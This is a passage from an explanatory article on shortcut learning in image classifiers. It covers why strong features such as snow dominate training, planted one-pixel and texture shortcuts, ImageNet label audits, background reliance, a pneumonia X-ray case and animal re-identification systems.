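Gwern accepts that biased datasets are a real problem but thinks the story exaggerates it. A modern network would be much less likely to learn overall brightness, because engineers usually start with a network that has already trained on a large and varied collection, and they randomly crop, brighten and recolour the training photos. This is a reasonable argument about brightness, although other shortcuts may survive such changes. (In 2022 researchers re-created the tank problem on purpose to test a possible remedy.)

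### Why snow can win in a very simple classifier

Training can favour snow over the dog when both predict the labels perfectly. Even a classifier with only two inputs will favour the stronger one.

Suppose the owner's program reduces each photo to two numbers. The first is +3 for snow and −3 for grass. The second is +1 if the animal has Rex's shape and −1 if it doesn't. In her album both numbers always have the same sign as the label, so they are equally predictive. The snow number is larger to represent the fact that snow fills much of the frame and changes many pixels. A logistic regression computes the total

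$$t=w_{\text{snow}}\,x_{\text{snow}}+w_{\text{shape}}\,x_{\text{shape}}$$

and answers "yes" if t is positive. The probability it gives to "yes" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Training starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them by *gradient descent*, the usual method of lowering the loss in small steps. With y = +1 for "yes" and y = −1 for "no", the loss on one photo is log(1 + e⁻ʸᵗ), and the direction that lowers it fastest is

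$$\frac{y}{1+e^{yt}}\,\bigl(x_{\text{snow}},\,x_{\text{shape}}\bigr).$$

Every "yes" photo has the features (3, 1) and every "no" photo has (−3, −1). Multiplying the features by y therefore gives (3, 1) for all 100 photos. Each training step adds some multiple of (3, 1) to the weights, so they stay in the ratio 3 to 1 however long training lasts.

With a step size of 1 and the loss averaged over the photos, the first step makes the weights 1.5 and 0.5. The classifier then gives these answers:

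| Photo | Contribution of snow | Contribution of shape | Total | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rex on snow | +4.5 | +0.5 | +5 | 99.3% |
| Rex on grass | −4.5 | +0.5 | −4 | 1.8% |
| Beagle on snow | +4.5 | −0.5 | +4 | 98.2% |
| Beagle on grass | −4.5 | −0.5 | −5 | 0.7% |

Snow is three times as strong as shape but contributes nine times as much to the total, because training gives it three times the weight and that weight then multiplies a feature three times as strong. Further training on the same photos only raises the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers. The ratio would also be 9 to 1 if every pixel had the same strength but snow covered nine pixels and the dog one, because each pixel would get the same weight.

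To reach a total of 1 on a "yes" photo, a rule that uses only shape needs a weight of 1, while one that uses only snow needs a weight of ⅓. Gradient descent on this kind of loss tends towards the rule that separates the two classes by the widest margin relative to the size of its weights. Researchers call this tendency *max-margin bias*, and it favours strong features because they need smaller weights.

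The calculation leaves out photos in which the two features disagree. If the owner added a few photos of Rex on grass, a two-feature rule would have to give shape more than three times the weight of snow to fit them all, and training would eventually find such a rule. But real photos contain thousands of numbers, which a classifier can use to memorise the exceptions instead.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. One feature always matched the label, and a shortcut ten times as strong matched it in 90% of the examples. On test data where the shortcut matched only 10% of the time, the model did no better than chance, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. Its training loss was almost zero, so it must have used the shortcut for most of the examples and overfitted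 to the exceptions. Six extra photos in Rex's album might do as little as those exceptions did to stop a classifier from relying on snow.

Puli and colleagues attribute the result to max-margin bias. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* argues that this can't be the only cause. It analyses linear models whose training examples fall into clusters of unequal size, such as many photos of Rex on snow and a few of Rex on grass. It uses a squared-error loss, which penalises a total for overshooting its target and so doesn't reward ever-wider margins. If the centres of the clusters have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the weight on a cluster's direction has size

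$$\frac{p}{v+p},$$

where p is the cluster's share of the training examples and v is the average variance within clusters. With shares of 90% and 10% and a variance of 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, or about five to one. With a variance of 0.01 they are 0.99 and 0.91, which is nearly equal. So when photos of the same kind vary a lot, the model relies more on whatever is common in the training set, even without a difference in strength.

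### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased and that bias appeared mainly in networks with nonlinear units. This doesn't contradict the two-feature calculation, because they use "bias" in a narrower sense.

They tested each model on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and scored how much more closely its answers followed the shortcut than the core feature. The *shortcut bias* is this score minus the best possible classifier's score. The two features often disagreed in the training data, so there was a definite best classifier, which a linear model could approach by giving the stronger feature a smaller weight.

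In Rex's album, snow and shape always predict the same label. Every rule that gives both features a positive weight is therefore equally accurate, so no single classifier is the best one to compare with. Nothing in the data corrects the 9-to-1 imbalance that training creates.

Hermann and colleagues also prove a contrast between linear networks and networks of *ReLU* units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. They study very wide networks with two layers and ask how much the learned function changes direction when one feature becomes slightly stronger. In a linear network, they prove, neither feature has more effect than the other. But the function that such a network learns in their analysis is proportional to

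$$a_1^{2}\mu_1 z_1+a_2^{2}\mu_2 z_2,$$

where a feature's value is z, its strength is a, and μ rises with its predictivity. If the features are equally predictive and have strengths 3 and 1, their contributions are again in the ratio 9 to 1. "Unbiased" here means that the function is no more sensitive to changes in one feature's strength than in the other's. It doesn't mean that the two features count equally.

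In a ReLU network the sensitivities do differ. The feature with the larger value of a²μ² has more influence, so a strong enough feature can outweigh a more predictive one. The proof uses an approximate description of the network, and the difference appears only in a ninth derivative, so the proof predicts the direction of the bias better than its size. In the experiments the bias could be large, reaching 0.53 in one example on a scale from −1 to 1.

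A feature's availability depends on how easy it is to extract as well as on its strength. Hermann and colleagues made some features harder to extract by passing them through several layers of random nonlinear transformations. With strength held equal, networks preferred the features that were easier to extract. This fits with *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions even when a more complicated one would predict better. Snow is probably both stronger and easier to extract than Rex's appearance. It fills much of the frame, and a program can detect it from the brightness of the lower half of the picture, whereas recognising Rex takes some combination of markings, ears and build.

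Hermann and colleagues also ran tests on more realistic pictures from Waterbirds, a collection made by pasting photos of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The networks had to tell waterbirds from land birds. The type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the team varied how reliably the background predicted it. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on mismatched pictures, such as a waterbird on land, fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier.

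They then made the background less available without changing how well it predicted the label. The networks relied more on the bird after each of these changes: enlarging the bird, cutting out parts of the background, removing the background's colour, and adding noise to the background. The owner might therefore get a better program just by cropping her photos closely around the dog, though that would not help it tell Rex from other huskies.

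### Shortcuts one pixel wide

A shortcut can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy even if it takes up only one pixel. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed this in *One-Pixel Shortcut* using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. For each category, they chose one pixel position and one colour, and gave that pixel that colour in every training photo of the category. They left the test photos unaltered. A ResNet-18 trained on the original photos got 94.01% of the test photos right, but one trained on the altered photos got 15.56%, where guessing would get 10%.

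A network trained on the original photos classified 99.52% of the altered ones correctly, so the altered photos still contained everything needed to recognise the objects. When the researchers moved the pixels onto photos from other categories, the network trained with the pixels chose the category that matched the pixel 72.43% of the time.

Because the two training sets differed only in these pixels, the pixels must have caused the drop in accuracy. This is the main advantage of planting a shortcut. In an ordinary photo collection, snow might coincide with the season, the camera and the dog's thicker coat, and it would be hard to say which of them the classifier had learned. But an experiment like this doesn't show how common such shortcuts are. Wu and colleagues wanted to stop people from training networks on other people's photos without permission, so they tried 8,192 combinations of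 position and colour for each category and kept the one that stood out most, whereas ordinary photo collections don't have a pixel like that in every picture.

Larger networks didn't avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues trained six versions of one architecture, with 0.37 million to 145.84 million parameters, and all scored between about 15% and 22% on the unaltered test photos, with no clear trend. Starting with a network that had already learned CIFAR-10 from the original photos didn't prevent the problem either, which weakens part of Gwern's argument.

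Random changes to the training photos worked much better. *Cutout*, which blanks out a random square in each photo, raised accuracy to 61.68%. Combining Cutout with a broader set of random distortions raised accuracy to 79.70%. These methods help because they sometimes cover or move the pixel. With four altered pixels per photo instead of one, Cutout alone reached only 20.15%. Snow would be even harder to remove this way, because a photo of Rex in January usually still shows snow after it is flipped, cropped or slightly recoloured.

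### Whether some architectures are safer

The star and moon experiment by Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the right architecture might prevent a shortcut, because some convolutional networks cannot use an object's location. Later comparisons of architectures have produced conflicting rankings.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white square of 4 × 4 pixels to every training image in four standard datasets, putting it in a different position for each category. They compared convolutional networks with *multilayer perceptrons*, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and *vision transformers*, which cut the image into patches and learn which of them to combine. All three did almost perfectly on test images with the square and much worse on images without it. The drop was largest for the transformers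 and smallest for the convolutional networks.

This ranking may depend on the kind of shortcut. Only the square's position distinguished one category from another, and convolutional networks are relatively poor at using position. In the one-pixel experiments, where colour could also differ between categories, convolutional networks did no better than transformers. The convolutional network DenseNet-121 fell to 11.45%, while the two small transformers scored about 18%. Suhail and Sethi also found that larger training steps and longer training both increased reliance on the square, so some of the differences between published rankings may come from training choices.

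Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, used texture as the shortcut. In one experiment, a small convolutional network and a small transformer had to name one of four shapes, each of which nearly always had its own texture in training. When the researchers swapped the textures, the convolutional network got 5.6% right and the transformer 3.8%. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, each of which always had its own texture in training, a transformer-type network got 48.0% right and a convolutional one 3.2%. The researchers warn against using such results to rank architectures in general.

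Whether a network was pretrained also affects which layers encode a shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that, on two image collections, transformers trained from scratch tended to encode the shortcut in earlier layers than pretrained ones did. Convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern.

The architecture seems to matter less than how reliably the shortcut predicts the label. Another experiment by Park and colleagues closely resembles the one with huskies and wolves. They took ten ways of turning an image into numbers, including several pretrained networks, left them unchanged, and trained a logistic regression on the output to recognise textured digits. They varied how often the texture matched the digit in training. With ten digits and ten textures, the two would match 10% of the time by chance.

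| Texture matched the digit in training | Right when textures followed the training pattern | Right when texture and digit conflicted | Followed the texture when they conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 76.6% | 56.8% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

Someone who looked only at the second column would choose the classifier in the last row, which almost never recognises a digit with the wrong texture. More encouragingly for Rex's owner, accuracy on conflicting images rose from 0.5% to 38.3% when a quarter of the training images broke the pattern. Degrading the images while leaving the texture perfectly predictive did not have this effect, and the classifiers got only 3.8% of the conflicting images right.

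Exceptions may have to remain in the training set, however. Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on CIFAR-10 photos with textures laid over them. Networks first trained on photos whose textures matched the category only at chance level correctly classified 30.5% of photos in which texture and category conflicted. The researchers then continued training on photos in which the texture reliably indicated the category. Accuracy on the conflicting photos fell to 4.7% after one pass through the new training photos and to zero after 48. If the owner's program learned from photos of Rex in every season and then kept training through a snowy winter, it might come to rely on snow.

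## Audits of datasets and working systems: mismatches nobody planted

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut because they had put it there. The photo collections used to train working classifiers come with no record of the shortcuts they contain. To find out what the labels mean and what else coincides with them, researchers have had people look at the pictures again, moved objects onto new backgrounds, and tested classifiers in places the training photos did not cover.

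### How ImageNet got its labels

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators collected its pictures. They took category names from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and entered each name into several image search engines. They also searched for each name with its broader category added, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and repeated the searches in other languages. Each picture's proposed label was the category whose search had found it. Paid workers on the website Mechanical Turk then saw a grid of pictures with a description of one category, and selected every picture that contained an example of it. A picture entered the collection if a convincing majority selected it.

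The workers who labeled ImageNet judged one proposed label at a time. They didn't have to say what a picture showed, and they didn't know what the other categories were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker looking for American Staffordshire terriers would have had little reason to leave out a Staffordshire bull terrier.

Tsipras and colleagues had new workers review 10,000 of the pictures engineers use to test classifiers, ten from each category. They gathered possible labels for each picture from the guesses of ten classifiers, added the official label, and dropped any label that few workers accepted. Other workers then chose one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one.

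Of the 10,000 pictures, 2,156 contained objects from two or more categories. Classifiers were roughly 10% less accurate on these than on the full set, but nearly all of the difference disappeared when the researchers accepted the name of any object in the picture. Many of the apparent mistakes were therefore correct names for other objects in the picture.

In 650 pictures, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the official label. Classifiers still gave the official label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, workers thought the main object in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, was the military uniform. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that classifiers learned a peculiarity of the collection: uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", but the helmets seldom appear in pictures labelled "military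 uniform". When both appear, "pickelhaube" is therefore more likely to match the official label. This explanation is plausible, although the researchers did not test it by removing the uniforms.

The design of the original task also shaped the labels. When workers repeated the task, they accepted some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the pictures. They sometimes accepted ten labels for a picture with only one object. They picked far fewer when they had to choose between labels.

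ImageNet has separate categories called "Eskimo dog, husky" and "Siberian husky", but workers often accepted both names for the same dog. EfficientNet-B7, one of the most accurate networks in the study, still averaged 74.2% accuracy on ten confusing pairs of categories, including the huskies. Tsipras and colleagues think this is because the search engines used to collect the images had kept the two categories in each pair fairly separate. On another ten pairs, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", the same network averaged 42.6%, and no classifier was much better than chance at telling the paired categories apart.

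If Rex's owner used a ready-made husky detector, it would therefore have learned to recognize a Siberian husky largely from the pictures a search engine returned for those words. The network may have learned a real difference between the breeds, or some other difference between the two sets of search results. Testing it on more pictures from the same searches would not show which.

### Mistakes in the labels and mistakes in the answers

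By 2022 the best classifiers made so few errors on ImageNet that people could check all of them. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed the 676 apparent mistakes that a network with three billion adjustable numbers made on about 20,000 test pictures. Earlier experts had listed every acceptable label for these pictures. A panel of five confirmed 378 of the mistakes. In the other 298 cases, about 44%, the panel found that the network's answer was correct or debatable, or that the original label was at fault. The network had labelled one ordinary-looking yellow car "taxi", for example. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found that the label was right.

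The reviewers could see the network's answer and its confidence, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They still judged that about 40% of the remaining mistakes would be obvious to a person who knew the categories.

They also sorted the 378 mistakes by probable cause. Confusion between similar things, such as two breeds of dog, accounted for 78.3%. They attributed 13.8%, or about 52 pictures, to misleading surroundings or other irrelevant cues. In one of these, the network labeled a picture "desktop computer" when it showed a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer in view.

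Fifty-two pictures in 20,000 is a small number, but the panel looked only at wrong answers. Most photos show things in their usual surroundings, so a classifier that relies on surroundings will usually be right, and the panel never saw those answers. If Vasudevan and colleagues had reviewed the snow classifier's held-out test in the same way, they would have had no mistakes to examine.

Specialists can also find faults that ordinary labellers would miss. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2023) had 20 people with graduate-level training or more check all 13,450 ImageNet test pictures of wild animals. They found that 12.3% had the wrong label, with error rates ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In the category "black-footed ferret", 48 of the 50 pictures showed something else. Black-footed ferrets are rare and nocturnal, and Luccioni and Rolnick say mix-ups like this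 happen because people see similar animals more often.

This scheme mismatch would raise a classifier's score on a held-out test. The same procedure produced ImageNet's training and test pictures, so the training pictures probably have the same fault. A classifier that had learned the common look-alike could score up to 96% in this category, while one that accepted only real black-footed ferrets would score 4%.

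Some of the other problems came from faulty categories, which better labelling could not fix. The experts found that 11.9% of the wildlife categories overlapped with another one. "Meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate categories, for example, although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose. Another 11.5% had no clear definition. The audit left out domestic breeds, so it gives no error rate for huskies.

Luccioni and Rolnick checked the labels against zoological species, which is the right standard for a conservation biologist. Someone who wanted photos of anything that looks like a ferret might be happy with most of the 48 "wrong" ones. The audit can show that the labels don't follow the stated definition, but a user may never have wanted that definition.

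### Why people disagree about a picture

Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, studied disagreement about labels. Ten contestants first searched a large public collection for pictures that a machine had probably labelled wrongly. They submitted 10,668 different picture-label pairs, using 23 labels such as "bird", "athlete" and "funeral". For each pair, 19 paid raters in the United States, India and Canada said whether the label applied. For 8,326 of the pairs, 14 new raters saw a machine's answer and said whether it was right.

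The two questions ask for the same information, but the verdict changed for 35.8% of the pairs. The verdict was "yes" or "no" if about two-thirds of the raters agreed, and "ambiguous" otherwise. Nearly all the changes were to or from "ambiguous", and only 15 pairs switched between "yes" and "no". No rater did both tasks, and the second had no Canadian raters, so some of the changes may come from the different raters rather than the wording. The contestants had also picked difficult pictures, so this rate would not apply to an ordinary photo library.

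Parrish and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement between raters. The first is that some pictures don't contain the answer. A photo of a table of food, for example, may not show whether the meal is a Thanksgiving dinner. The second is the raters' background. For one drawing, 67% of the American raters accepted the label "bird", 60% of the Canadians rejected it, and all the Indian raters said they were unsure. The third is the task. After allowing for differences between individual raters, the researchers found that the choice of task explained 7.9% of the remaining variation on its own, the label 5.7% and the rater's country 1.0%. Country is a crude measure of background, so the last figure probably understates how much background matters.

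Rex's owner would not hesitate over most photos of her dog, but she might hesitate over one of her living room with a framed portrait of Rex on the wall. For that photo, she might answer "Is Rex in this picture?" differently from "Is this a picture of Rex?"

### Animals at unfamiliar cameras

A classifier trained on correct labels can still fail when the background changes. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* using photos from camera traps, which biologists leave outdoors to photograph passing animals automatically. Each camera stays in one place, so many of its photos share a background, and no photographer chooses the composition.

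The researchers used 57,868 photos from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on photos from ten of the locations, which they randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured. They then tested it on photos taken at those ten locations on other days, and on photos from nine locations it had never seen. The region and the 15 kinds of animal it had to recognise were the same throughout.

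| Photos | Errors at familiar locations | Errors at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping more than halved the errors at both familiar and new locations, but the network still made more than twice as many at the new ones. Cropped photos still contain some background, and they keep the lighting and camera angle. The figures therefore measure the combined effect of everything that changes with location, including the background.

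Each location also had its own mix of animals. A network could reduce its training errors by learning which animals usually appear at each camera, much as the snow classifier uses snow to identify Rex. The overall mix was similar at the familiar and new locations, so a change in that mix is unlikely to explain the extra errors.

Biologists who want to use such systems face this problem every time they set up a new camera. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy sometimes collapsed when people used a classifier in another region, partly because of the backgrounds and partly because of species it had never seen. They proposed using a general animal detector first, then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled local photos. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the 2018 photos with photos from the Serengeti to test how well classifiers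 transfer between continents.

### Whether newer models rely less on backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photos and pasted them onto other backgrounds, to separate the background from everything else that changes with location. They sorted the photos into nine broad categories, including dogs, birds and vehicles. In one test set, each object had a background from another photo in its own category, so a dog might appear where a different dog had been. In another, the background came from a random category. Both sets contain the same kind of pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, which Xiao and colleagues call the *background gap*, measures the effect of the background's category.

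They also trained networks on photos with the objects removed. These networks classified around 40–50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background caused a network to label the picture with the background's category.

More accurate networks generally handled changed backgrounds better, even though they were also better at predicting the category from the background alone. Training a network on randomly swapped backgrounds raised its accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it on unaltered photos. Backgrounds provide useful information about the category, so a network that ignores them loses some accuracy when objects appear in their usual settings.

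Many newer systems learn from pictures and their captions instead of a fixed list of categories. The best known is CLIP, which classifies a photo by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports results on the 2020 test for networks trained with two such methods, InfoNCE and SigLIP.

| Networks | Right, background from the same category | Right, background from a random category | Background gap |
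|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, trained on the nine categories | 76.2–91.0% | 54.2–78.0% | 12.6–22.0 points |
| 2020, trained on all of ImageNet | 69.7–85.4% | 56.1–77.6% | 6.0–13.6 points |
| 2026, InfoNCE | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 points |
| 2026, SigLIP | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 points |

The 2026 networks had a final classifier trained on the nine categories, so it is fairer to compare them with the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on those categories. The gap is slightly smaller in the 2026 networks. But some 2020 networks trained on all of ImageNet had a smaller gap than either of the caption-trained networks. The comparison is rough because the 2026 networks used a different architecture and different training data.

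Removing the background altogether works much better on this test. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a separate program to outline every object in a picture and then classified one outlined object by itself. Accuracy was close to 100% on the randomly swapped backgrounds and on Waterbirds. They regard choosing which object to classify as the unsolved part, and one of their methods for choosing it uses the correct label, which an ordinary user would not have.

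Newer tests show that backgrounds still have a substantial effect. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects from 918 ImageNet categories onto 1,137 backgrounds and varied how unrelated the two were. To measure this, they used the weights that a trained classifier assigns to each category. If u and v are the lists of weights for two categories, the distance between them is

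$$D(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is small when the lists point in similar directions. They averaged this over ten classifiers, after putting the distances on a common scale.

All 35 models the researchers tested, including CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew, losing between 9 and 19 points from the most related backgrounds to the least related. Natural scenes caused most of the drop, and in some human settings accuracy rose with distance. The smooth decline also depends on measuring distance the way classifiers do. Distances taken from WordNet or CLIP's text encoder produced curves of a different shape.

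Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one transformer. In some of its mistakes, many patches of the picture still pointed to the right object. Using those patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures they analysed. So a network may fail on an odd background even when it has detected the object.

The effect varies greatly between kinds of object. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared each result with the same objects on plain grey. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for 20 ImageNet classifiers.

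| Object | On grass | On snow | On the sea | On a building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| Cat | −23.9 | −20.3 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Horse | −9.0 | −10.7 | −8.6 | −13.8 |
| Aeroplane | −44.1 | −30.2 | −36.5 | −51.3 |

Snow made essentially no difference to how well the classifiers recognised dogs. But they only had to choose between eight kinds of object, and any breed counted as "dog". ImageNet has so many dog categories that an unsure classifier may put a good deal of probability on dogs whatever the background. The result also covers only classifiers that had finished training. Ribeiro and colleagues started with a network that could already recognise objects, and the new classifier they trained on top of it still learned to rely on snow.

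Researchers also disagree about how many errors the background causes. CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photos, has an easy half and a hard half, which is meant to contain unusual backgrounds. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) found that CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones. They hid parts of each picture, much as LIME does, to find the patches that mattered most, then checked whether these lay on the animal or behind it. They traced only 6.23% of the errors in the easy half and 7.26% in the hard half to the background. Most of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

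Agarwal and colleagues then used an image-editing program to put objects from 33 categories into 20 settings each. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, but it hardly changed for some categories and fell by more than 50 points for others. The program may have altered the objects as well as the settings, so the background may explain only part of the drop. Their analysis of CounterAnimals is also a good reason not to treat lower accuracy as a direct measure of reliance on backgrounds.

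Captions can also create labelling problems. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP was less easily misled by irrelevant cues than ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet's categories, and that larger versions of CLIP did better. But CLIP did worse when a name had two meanings, such as "crane" (a bird or a machine).

Many people now ask about photos using chatbots that accept pictures. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which GPT-5 answered 50 simple questions about whether an object was in a picture. Its F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, was a perfect 100. The researchers then used the same pictures to ask about objects that didn't fit the scene, or missing objects that would have fitted it, and the score fell to about 61. For example, GPT-5 missed a prominent train in a picture of an office. However, the new questions concerned different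 objects, and some may have been harder to see. GPT-5 scored 78.6 on the full set of 2,000 questions, which the researchers had also chosen to be difficult.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how often misleading cues cause errors in ordinary questions. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 questions about pictures wrong. The researchers had it flag errors that an irrelevant cue might explain, and people then confirmed 194 of those it flagged, or about 1.7% of all the errors. That is probably an underestimate, since people checked only the flagged errors.

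From 124 of these cases, Yang and colleagues generated new pictures containing the same cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions about them correctly, compared with 83% of ordinary questions. Guessing would have scored 41%. OpenAI's newer o3 did little better, with 50% and 85%. In a separate run, warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score on these pictures from 43% to 58%. The researchers had built the test around GPT-4o's own errors and kept only cues that clearly misled at least one leading model, so a low score was to be expected. Companies have since replaced the models in both sets of results with stronger ones.

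### An X-ray classifier that learned the hospital

An image classifier can rely on a piece of metal in an X-ray, just as it can rely on snow in a photo of a dog. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Technicians place a small metal token on the patient, which shows up in the corner of the picture. Heatmaps of the areas that most influenced the network showed that it had learned to detect the token. Each hospital's technicians put the token in a slightly different place, so its position helped the network predict how common pneumonia was among that hospital's patients.

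Nobody had planned this; the technicians were following their usual routine. The token has nothing to do with the patient's lungs, and it helped predict pneumonia only because the researchers had combined X-rays from hospitals with different rates of pneumonia.

Such a classifier could pass a test and still fail at a new hospital, as some invented numbers show. Suppose hospital A X-rays mostly very ill people, and 800 of its 1,000 patients have pneumonia, while at hospital B only 100 of 1,000 do. A classifier that answers "pneumonia" when the token is where A's technicians put it, and "no pneumonia" otherwise, gets 800 patients right at A and 900 at B, or 85% overall. It would score about the same on a held-out test of more patients from both hospitals. At a third hospital, technicians place the token as A's do, but only 10% of patients have pneumonia. The classifier would diagnose all of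 them with pneumonia and be right about 10%.

The overall score hides the fault, but testing the two original hospitals separately would reveal it, because within each hospital the classifier gives every patient the same answer.

More X-rays from A and B would not necessarily help. In this example, 200 healthy patients at A and 100 sick ones at B already contradict the rule, so the data do separate pneumonia from the token. But when an X-ray is hard to read, knowing the hospital improves the guess. The most accurate classifier for these two hospitals would therefore use the token, just as the most accurate skin-cancer classifier might use a surgeon's ink. It would rely on a fact about the hospitals that may be false elsewhere.

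Whether that is a fault depends on what the classifier is for. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, analysed 65 of them closely, and found that researchers object to such features on four grounds. A feature may be irrelevant to the task, fail to carry over to new data, differ from what a person would use, or cause harm. These objections can conflict. For example, a doctor might well consider where a patient came from, so a classifier that relies on the hospital may be using something a person would use too.

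Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is "spurious" depends mostly on what the developer or user intended, and rarely on the data itself. An administrator who wants to forecast the number of pneumonia cases at hospitals A and B might find a program that recognises the hospital useful. A doctor at A already knows where she works and needs to know which of her patients are ill. Both could train a program on the same X-rays with the same labels, but a heatmap that highlighted the token would indicate a problem only for the doctor.

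## Studies of recognising one particular animal

Most of these audits tested whether a classifier could name a kind of thing, such as a dog or a ferret, but Rex's owner wants to recognise one particular dog. Biologists who follow individual turtles or zebras from year to year call this task *re-identification*. Their systems work differently from a breed classifier, and several teams have measured how well such systems can identify an animal by its surroundings.

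### Matching a photo to a known dog

A breed classifier has a fixed list of answers, so engineers have to retrain it to add one. Re-identification systems usually measure how alike two photos are instead. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (BC, Chaudhary and Nepal, 2026) clearly describes such a system, which recognises cattle by the ridges on their muzzles, and the same steps would work for Rex.

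A network turns each photo into an *embedding*, here a list of 512 numbers. Training on many other animals has adjusted the network so that photos of the same animal get similar lists. The owner supplies a few reference photos of Rex, and the system averages their embeddings and stores the result as Rex's *prototype*. She can add the neighbour's husky in the same way, without any retraining. When a new photo p arrives, the system computes its embedding f(p) and compares it with every stored prototype g. It scales all these lists to length 1, so multiplying two of them together number by number and adding up the products gives their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for a perfect match. The best score is

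$$s(p)=\max_j\; f(p)\cdot g_j.$$

If s(p) reaches a threshold, the system names the dog with that prototype. Otherwise it answers "unknown". (Some systems use a distance, such as 1 minus the similarity, and accept a match below a threshold.) With invented scores and a threshold of 0.70, the answers might be:

| New photo | Similarity to Rex | Similarity to the neighbour's husky | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
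| Rex in July | 0.84 | 0.58 | Rex |
| The neighbour's husky | 0.61 | 0.88 | neighbour's husky |
| A husky from another town | 0.66 | 0.52 | unknown |
| Rex from behind | 0.63 | 0.55 | unknown |

Without a threshold, the system would label the husky from another town "Rex", because Rex is the closest match on file. The threshold prevents that mistake but also rejects the photo of Rex from behind. Lowering it to 0.60 would accept that photo but also the other husky, so no threshold classifies both correctly.

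Rex's prototype can encode snow even though the owner trains nothing here and her labels can't train the network to detect it. An embedding describes the whole picture, so if the network's 512 numbers encode the ground as well as the dog, the average of photos of Rex on snow will encode the snow too.

### When the right answer is "none of these"

BC and colleagues tested two networks on 249 cattle from one American herd. When every photo showed an animal already on file, both networks identified it correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers then added cattle that were not on file. They used one group of these to set a threshold meant to wrongly accept 1% of photos of unknown animals, then tested it on another group. One network wrongly accepted 1.03% and recognised 96.5% of the photos of cattle on file. The other, MegaDescriptor, which other researchers had already trained on many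 species, recognised 98.2% but wrongly accepted 2.44%. It had separated known from unknown cattle better in the earlier tests, but its threshold was less accurate on new animals.

These error rates are low, but a photo library may contain far more photos of other dogs than of Rex. If it held 200 photos of Rex and 10,000 of other dogs, and the cattle error rates applied, MegaDescriptor would return about 196 photos of Rex and 244 of other dogs. More than half of the album would show the wrong dog. The other network would return about 193 photos of Rex and 103 of other dogs.

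Mistakes in setting up the test can matter more than the choice of network. In an early version of the cattle test, some animals meant to be unknown to the network had been in its training data, and some cattle were recorded under two names. The measured recognition rate, with false acceptances limited to one per thousand, averaged 23.8% and varied greatly. After the researchers fixed these and other faults, the rate was 93.6% for the same kind of network.

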